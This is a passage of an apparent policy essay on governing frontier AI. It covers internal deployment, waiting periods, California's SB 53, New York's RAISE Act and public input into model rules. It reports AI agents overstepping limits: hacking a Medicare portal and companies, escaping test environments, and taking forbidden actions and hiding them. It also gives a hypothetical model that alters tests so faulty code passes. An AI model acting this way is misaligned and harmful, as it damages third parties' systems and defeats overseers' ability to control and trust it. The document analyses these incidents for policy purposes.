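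But the hospital also has its own software, perhaps an old booking system that nobody else uses, and the Linux Foundation won't check that. A published fix can also help attackers, who can study it to find the original flaw and then look for machines that nobody has updated. The organisations with the weakest security are therefore the most exposed, and the least likely to have the staff to apply for access or the money to pay for it.

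Selective access also affects competition. A large bank that can scan its systems with the best available model has an advantage over a smaller rival without access. Amazon and Google, which were among the first partners, have also invested in Anthropic. The world depends heavily on their software, so they may have been chosen fairly, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a partner was chosen to protect the public or for commercial reasons.

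The company holds the greatest power. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic could in theory have used the software flaws for its own purposes. There is no sign that it did, but for several weeks a private company had the means to break into much of the world's software, and outsiders depended largely on its good conduct.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, bringing together companies and the public sector, might eventually be best placed to do such work. This seems right, because deciding who gets a powerful security tool is more like licensing than ordinary sales. Such a body could publish its criteria, reserve places for hospitals and smaller countries, and hear appeals. In October, though, Anthropic expanded its own verification programme, so security teams still have to apply to the company that sells the model.

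### The first release is to staff

Anthropic's most consequential early decision was probably to let its own employees use Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the company announced Project Glasswing and 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued that an unreleased model can be dangerous even if nobody is using it, because a thief could copy its weights. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast them before training.

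Anthropic took one step in this direction. It explains in the system card that early results during the training of Mythos Preview were worrying enough that, for the first time, it arranged a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. The review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's internal systems. Staff then used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks, according to an Anthropic risk report.

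One day of review was not enough to find every problem. Anthropic concluded that the model was the best aligned it had trained, but acknowledged that early internal versions had occasionally taken actions they clearly weren't allowed to take, and more rarely had seemed to hide them. Late in the process, it also found problems with its own tests that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and place too much trust in monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The company deserves credit for publishing these findings, which are good evidence that a brief review can miss serious problems.

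GovAI think tank researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning gave a broader warning at a briefing in Washington on September 29. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Chan as saying that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he didn't say which.

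OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted part of this. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the Hugging Face test, and Anthropic said in July that when its Claude models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring and filters used in its public products.

These admissions concern tests, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary use, such as an engineer asking an unreleased model to tidy up some code. But Chan also doubted that developers' published tests reflect how they use their models. If that doubt is justified, a company can publish an accurate system card for the public version while its staff use a considerably less restricted one.

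This makes it less reassuring when a developer responds to a dangerous model in the usual way, by delaying its public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes such delays unless the developer also delays further development and internal use. Otherwise the company keeps benefiting from the model in its own research, and outsiders have less chance to see what it can do. Anthropic's pause on general releases has this weakness, although the company has separately postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January.

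### Only released models in AI research

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), argues that companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models in their own AI research. Brinton estimates from a METR chart that, from late February to late September, the models available to most Anthropic employees scored about five points higher than the company's public models on an index of general ability. Brinton believes this gap hides progress from the public and intensifies the race between developers.

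Under this rule, if Anthropic decided that a model was too dangerous to sell, it could no longer use that model to build a better one, so the company would bear part of the burden of its own caution. Companies could still earn money from their released models, and Brinton expects that the United States could keep its lead over China.

But the rule could also tempt a company to release a model too soon. In spring 2026, it would have forced Anthropic to choose between releasing Mythos Preview without adequate safeguards and keeping it out of AI research for 15 weeks. Waiting would have been safer, but a company with a close competitor might well have released the model.

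The split between Fable and Mythos creates another difficulty for Brinton's rule. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it was unclear whether this counted as releasing the underlying model, since the public couldn't use the abilities that the safeguards blocked. If it did count, Anthropic's researchers could work with an unrestricted version that nobody outside the company has seen. If it didn't, Anthropic might have to apply its public safeguards to its own researchers, including those who need to study dangerous behaviour. The rule would need an exception for safety research, and someone would have to police it.

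### A fixed testing period for each checkpoint

The other proposal would let staff use a model before the public does, but only after a waiting period. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers use each checkpoint of a covered model internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after they file its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. It changes if the weights change, so an auditor with access can check that the model in use is the one that went through the waiting period.

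Lawmakers would set the period, perhaps starting at 10 days and rising to 90. The longer period would leave time for slower problems to appear, such as those that arise when a model works on long tasks, keeps memories or operates in large groups. The developer could continue to train the model in the meantime. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, such as countering another model that was already doing damage.

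Suppose the company behind Heron saves a checkpoint, A, on March 1, 2027. A week later, testers find that A sometimes alters a test so that faulty code passes. Engineers correct this with further training, which produces a new checkpoint, B.

| Event | 10-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers file the hash of checkpoint A | March 1 | March 1 |
| Testers find the fault | March 8 | March 8 |
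| Engineers file the hash of the corrected checkpoint B | March 9 | March 9 |
| Staff may use A | March 11 | May 30 |
| Staff may use B | March 19 | June 7 |

The waits overlap, so the company doesn't lose 10 days each time it saves a checkpoint. Its staff work with a model that is at least 10 days old. The rule also sets a minimum wait without requiring any particular test result, so on March 11 the company could lawfully give its staff A, fault included, instead of waiting another eight days for B.

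A wait of 10 days is short by current standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release in August 2025. Still, 10 days is much longer than the one day Anthropic allowed for Mythos Preview.

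### Costs and loopholes

The most obvious drawback is slower research, including research that might benefit medicine or make AI safer. A company would also have to delay its own corrections, as it does with B in the example. If engineers found a serious fault in a model that staff were already using, the repaired version would have to go through a new waiting period unless the auditor agreed that the fault was an emergency. The company would also have to protect weights that it couldn't yet use. Foreign developers might not have to wait at all.

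annawang's wording largely prevents a developer from avoiding the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count. The rule covers a model family once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new wait. But someone still has to define "substantially", and the developer makes the first judgement, though it would face a penalty for getting this wrong.

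Other loopholes look harder to close:

- A team could give Heron real research problems, call the work safety testing and keep the answers.
- Training itself can be useful work. If Heron practises by making the company's own software faster, the company could use the faster software immediately, even though nobody has officially started using Heron.
- The hash covers only the weights. After the wait, engineers could connect the same weights to new tools or run thousands of copies together, and the testers might never have examined that arrangement.

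An auditor who could read the records of internal use might catch the first two. Lawmakers could address the third by requiring another test whenever a company greatly expands a model's permissions.

The rule would also have done little to prevent the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and the waiting period permits tests. A longer testing period could increase the risk of escape if the test environment were insecure. The waiting period therefore has to come with secure isolation, like the controls OpenAI introduced in the autumn.

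### Anthropic's 14-day trial

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a legal limit on how quickly AI can help to improve AI, writing on November 30, weeks after Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

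Anthropic's commitment is narrower than annawang's proposal. For two weeks, the company won't use a new frontier model for research aimed at improving later ones, but it could still use the model for other internal work, such as writing product code. A mistake in that work could damage the company's systems or someone else's.

Forecasters have estimated how long such waits would delay AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay AI far beyond human ability by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

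The delays are fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. Both estimates use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also describes his figures as highly uncertain. Still, the estimates seem a reasonable guide to the rough size of the delays. If society needs several more years to prepare for such systems, a waiting period is unlikely to provide them.

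The wait may be more valuable as time for testing. Two weeks would have given Anthropic's reviewers 14 times as long with Mythos Preview before researchers used it to improve later models, and some of the problems that surfaced afterwards might have come up sooner. The wait doesn't guarantee that the company will use the time well, and for now Anthropic decides for itself when a model is advanced enough for the wait to apply. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. If they can see the records of internal use, they could check that researchers actually wait.

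## Disclosure required by law: California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 makes some safeguards mandatory for frontier developers, unlike Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's pilot with outside assessors, which the companies could end. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, tell the state about risks from internal use of their models, and report certain serious incidents. The state's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't comply, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release.

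SB 53's formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. 100,000 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

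A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, so the law can apply long before release. Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company behind Heron would be one.

A university laboratory would almost certainly fall outside the law, as would a firm that found a way to build a dangerous model with less computing power. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would have only the lighter duties, even if its model were as capable as Heron. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

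### What the public can read

A large developer's published framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, responds when a model reaches them, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

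These requirements all concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

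The company can decide what its framework promises. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain their approach. But a large developer must then do what it has promised, which could encourage vague promises. A company that promises to test Heron every week breaks the law if it misses a week, so it might promise to test "as appropriate" instead, which would be hard to violate.

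A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must explain the type of redaction and keep the original for five years.

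SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. The company could therefore use Heron internally for a year, and let outsiders test it, without publishing a transparency report.

### What only the state receives

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

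All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

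If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

The fourth kind is the most useful before release because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. But the exception for tests may be hard to apply, since a developer could argue that the test was designed to produce the awkward result.

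### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before officials do. If an engineer responsible for monitoring Heron finds that a manager has switched off alerts that the company's framework promises to check, SB 53 lets her report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The company can't forbid this by contract or punish her for it.

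If the company fires her and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, a harder standard to meet. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't receive that report.

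These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who noticed the missing alerts would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or foreign governments.

A large developer that breaks its disclosure duties or its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but this penalty doesn't apply to them. For large developers, $1 million is very little next to the cost of training a frontier model, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may deter them more.

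### From model cards to system cards

Developers published safety information before any law required it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses, its limits and how well it works for different groups of people. For example, a model card for facial analysis software might show that the software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women.

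A general-purpose model is harder to describe this way because it has no single task and its risks depend partly on the filters and tools around it. In 2023, OpenAI released a longer system card with GPT-4, covering the dangers testers found and the measures OpenAI took against them. Today's system cards may also cover whether a model deceives its overseers and how the developer used it before release, as Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview did. Under SB 53, a system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

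The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
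| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were least open about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

The researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall from 58 to 40 doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. Still, the gap between 95 and 14 shows how much voluntary disclosure varies between companies. A company can apparently publish almost everything on the list, but most choose not to. The index measures only openness, so a company could score well by describing an unsafe model in detail.

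SB 53 won't fill most of these gaps. The transparency report it requires doesn't have to cover training data, computing power or effects on society, though a separate California law requires a summary of the data used to train generative AI. SB 53 does add a legal duty to tell the truth about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### "Trust but verify"

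The thinking behind SB 53 comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts prepared for Newsom after his veto. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence. Public bodies, in turn, gain the means to check what the companies say. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules, which is meant to ease the evidence dilemma.

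It is also a reasonable response to Collingridge's dilemma, because a reporting duty is easy to change and may reveal problems before a technology becomes entrenched. But SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries written by the companies, and the law doesn't provide for on-site inspections, require outside audits or let the office test models. Kwon and Casper found no independent way under the law to check whether a summary matches what happens inside a company.

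The Carnegie study accepts that California needs stronger institutions for evaluating AI and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. An Australian case from the law's first year shows how much a developer may be able to leave out.

### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government body. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

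OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tips from the public. The company wrote that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

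The Australian government was slow as well. Staff noticed the email after about 36 hours, and nine days passed before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach. When Albanese made it public, he said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He also criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

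OpenAI is a large frontier developer, and SB 53 was already in force. If the agent's model was above the computing threshold, the main duties would have applied as follows.

| Duty under SB 53 | Did it apply to the breach? |
|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | Probably not, because the breach doesn't seem to match any of the four kinds |
| Warn an authority within 24 hours | No. There was no imminent risk of death or serious injury |
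| Publish a transparency report | No. OpenAI was using the agent internally |
| Follow the company's own framework | Yes, but the required parts concern catastrophic risk |
| Send summaries of internal-use assessments | Yes, but OpenAI could leave out the breach if no assessment covered it |
| Protect employees who report a danger | Yes, for covered employees who reasonably suspected a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 |

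The 15-day reporting duty is the hardest to rule out. OpenAI had arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody was hurt, and the breach caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for reporting is deception, but the published account describes an agent that got past a government server's defences, not one that tricked its own developer. If the agent's records showed that it had hidden its actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and the behaviour also showed a greater risk of catastrophe, the company might have had to report it.

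If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had until about August 27 to tell California, because the 15 days run from discovery. SB 53 would not have required it to tell Australia. The law has no general duty to notify the victim of an incident, which seems its most obvious omission, because the victim is the one who can fix the vulnerability.

A high threshold makes some sense, because a small state office could miss the serious cases if companies reported every odd action by an agent. But an agent breaking into a government computer is not trivial, and a similar break-in at a hospital or power company could do far more damage. California could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to this rule, since its signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model.

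On September 28, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the access and the response. Earlier that month, after agents had misused a German wiki, OpenAI said the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment in training and testing, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI planned its own reporting framework, but Fortune reported that some safety researchers objected because it would be voluntary.

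### What a report on internal models could contain

SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk without specifying what they should say about the models. Charnock and colleagues propose four kinds of information.

**Capabilities.** The company would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of its internal computing they use. This could reveal a jump in ability months before release. Competitors could also learn that a new model is coming and feel pressure to speed up. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving regulators the details first and publishing them after a short delay.

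**Usage** covers the tasks the models perform, how long they work without human direction, and how many of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A company may worry about exposing its methods or being criticized for giving models too much freedom. A public summary can protect the methods, but regulators may still disapprove of what they learn.

**Safety mitigations.** The company would describe its monitoring, how it has tried to defeat that monitoring, and how its models score on tests of misalignment. This disclosure carries the greatest security risk because a detailed account could help a thief or a misaligned model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues would share the exact design only with regulators and trusted evaluators.

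Governance includes who can use a company's models, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour. A company that expects to publish its findings might look less hard for problems. It might also point to a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own.

Charnock and colleagues want an update every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prioritise four items for companies that find the full list too much: the behaviour the company watches for and its planned response, how internal models differ from public ones, the safeguards in place, and the human review of changes to training.

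Such a report could have told Californian officials before June that some of OpenAI's internal agents had internet access and fewer safeguards than its public products. The officials might then have asked what would stop an agent from attacking a website, but they would have had to take the answer on trust. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think companies have weak incentives to mislead, since a written claim can be used against them later. That seems optimistic for internal models, because outsiders may never see the evidence that would expose a false claim.

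### New York's RAISE Act

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text adopts some of California's key definitions. The original bill would have let the attorney general see companies' unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the final law, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports instead.

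| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of large developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months by default, confidential | Every three months, confidential |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the most serious risks | None in the Act |
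| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the penalties, and Kwon and Casper describe most of the other differences. New York's registration rule is an improvement because officials can't supervise a company they don't know about. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17 to enforce the law, and that registration has opened. The 72-hour deadline would have helped Australia only if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, and New York's definition probably wouldn't have covered it either.

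Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that affect both states. First, neither law defines "extensive" internal use, so a company can argue that its employees are still only testing a model. Second, the laws are written as if models change in distinct steps. A company might assess an internal model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March, the model could be much more capable, even though the company classed each change as too small to disclose. Third, officials receive summaries without the underlying test data.

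Giving officials stronger powers wouldn't necessarily solve the last problem. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let them demand code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would affect only models that leave the developer, so a company that used its model only internally could ignore a duty to take part for years.

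### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and other losses of control. He sued under two laws that are older and broader than SB 53. One prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares.

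The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models securely and under close supervision, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, and that it broke its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

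The investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Because reports under SB 53 are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI had reported any of the other incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Even a subpoena may not bring full disclosure, since the complaint accuses the company of answering with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents.

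Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court might instead count misleading statements, for example. It could also make OpenAI return money or give up profits.

The request for binding orders matters more because, if Bonta wins, a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which no official can do under SB 53. That would hold OpenAI fully accountable, but only after the damage has been done. A case this complicated may also take years, and by then OpenAI will probably be testing very different models.

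### Too weak or too burdensome?

Critics who find SB 53 too weak can cite the Medicare breach, which the law's main reporting duty probably didn't cover. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. SB 53 addresses such uses mostly through private summaries. People affected by a company's experiments can't read these summaries, so they have no basis for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

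Supporters reply that the law is a first step, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Carnegie study credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A stricter law might have failed, as SB 1047 did.

Companies complain instead that each state will add its own forms and deadlines. A developer that discovers a serious incident in 2027 may have three days to report it in New York and 15 in California. Before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI urged him to treat companies that met federal or European rules as compliant. The law partly does this by letting California accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, if one exists. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential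 reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could reduce some duplication if the states agreed on what the reports should contain.

The direct cost of complying looks manageable. SB 53 exempts companies below the computing threshold, and Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense of fuller reports to come from setting up the process, since large developers already produce system cards and test results. A stronger objection is that the law could discourage careful work. A company must summarise "any assessment" of internal risk, so it has less to report if it assesses less, and it faces less legal risk if its published framework promises little. Minimum standards for assessments and frameworks would reduce these incentives, but would also make the law stricter and harder to update.

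In 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed. It must combine the cases and remove the companies' names. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may also have to leave out much of the detail that would help others avoid the same mistakes.

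## Public input and public consent: from Collective Constitutional AI to calls for a ban

SB 53 lets Californians read a company's safety framework, but it gives them no say in what the company builds. Some developers have voluntarily asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public participation in technology, had about a thousand Americans choose rules for a chatbot. Some people want a say in whether companies should build the most powerful systems at all. Since October 2025, opponents of the AI industry's plans have tried an open letter, local votes, a lawsuit and a bill in Congress.

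### Rules from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and those choices determine which responses earn a reward in training. In 2023, Anthropic's employees still chose the principles. Anthropic's post about its public input experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, acknowledges that this gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting the model's values. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the method suited public input because ordinary people can read written principles and suggest changes to them.

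For their paper *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. To qualify, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family and read about it in the news.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They began with 21 examples and could add their own statements after voting on 30. In total they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then turned the votes into a constitution:

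1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible. That left 275.
2. Software sorted the participants into groups that tended to vote alike. It found two.
3. The researchers gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus", which is the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other.
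4. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of about 0.72.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Multiplying the shares protects the smaller group. If 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its score is 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59, so it fails even though about 85% of all participants support it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. That seems only partly right. Either group could keep a principle out, but people too few to form their own voting group, such as members of a small religion, get no such protection.

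The scoring also left out some of the hardest questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution doesn't settle which should come first.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe what the model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what it should avoid.

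### Two models that differed only in their rules

Anthropic trained two small models for comparison, one on each constitution. It kept everything else the same, including the data, the settings and the number of training steps.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
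| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The bias test describes a situation without enough information to answer a question, then checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. Anthropic called the difference between the two models "clear but small". It was largest for disability and physical appearance, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. People who tried both models found them about equally helpful and harmless.

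The public's rules also changed how the model answered questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public's model refused more often on political surveys, so its responses were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the participants had asked for impartiality and may not have wanted a chatbot that shared their opinions.

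Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution, which is a large gap in the experiment. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. Anthropic used the same prompts to train both models and later called this a likely mistake, since some of the public's principles were irrelevant to those prompts. The team wasn't sure it could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors, so a citizens' group that wanted to repeat the experiment would probably need a company's cooperation.

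### Public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people disagree, and ranked four possible responses to each prompt. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave.

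The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. They differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate the agreement, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

OpenAI's staff turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

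Anthropic has recently relied more on invited experts. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers in *Claude's Constitution*, but the lead authors work for the company. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

In one of those discussions, scholars of character formation talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, which led Anthropic to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests when the tool was part of its decision-making. The company doesn't yet know whether the reminder or just the pause made the difference. This promising result came from listening to people outside the industry, but Anthropic chose whom to invite, and its guests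 could only give advice.

### Acceptance and acceptability

All of these exercises concerned how a model should behave, not whether the company should build it, how quickly, or what risks the company could take during testing. In 2023 the moderators removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI, because it wasn't about the model's values. The choice of method had limited what the public could ask for, though the removal was reasonable, since a constitution gives a model no way to check anyone's record. Huang and colleagues warn that their work doesn't cover a company's governance decisions and could distract people from them.

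Votes like these can measure social acceptance. Japan's 2017 panel also sought acceptance when it wrote principles to win over users. Social acceptability, however, depends on good reasons and a fair process.

A town with no other employer may welcome a chemical plant that poisons its river, but the residents' acceptance doesn't make the plant acceptable. People can also reject something acceptable, such as a safe vaccine, because of a rumour.

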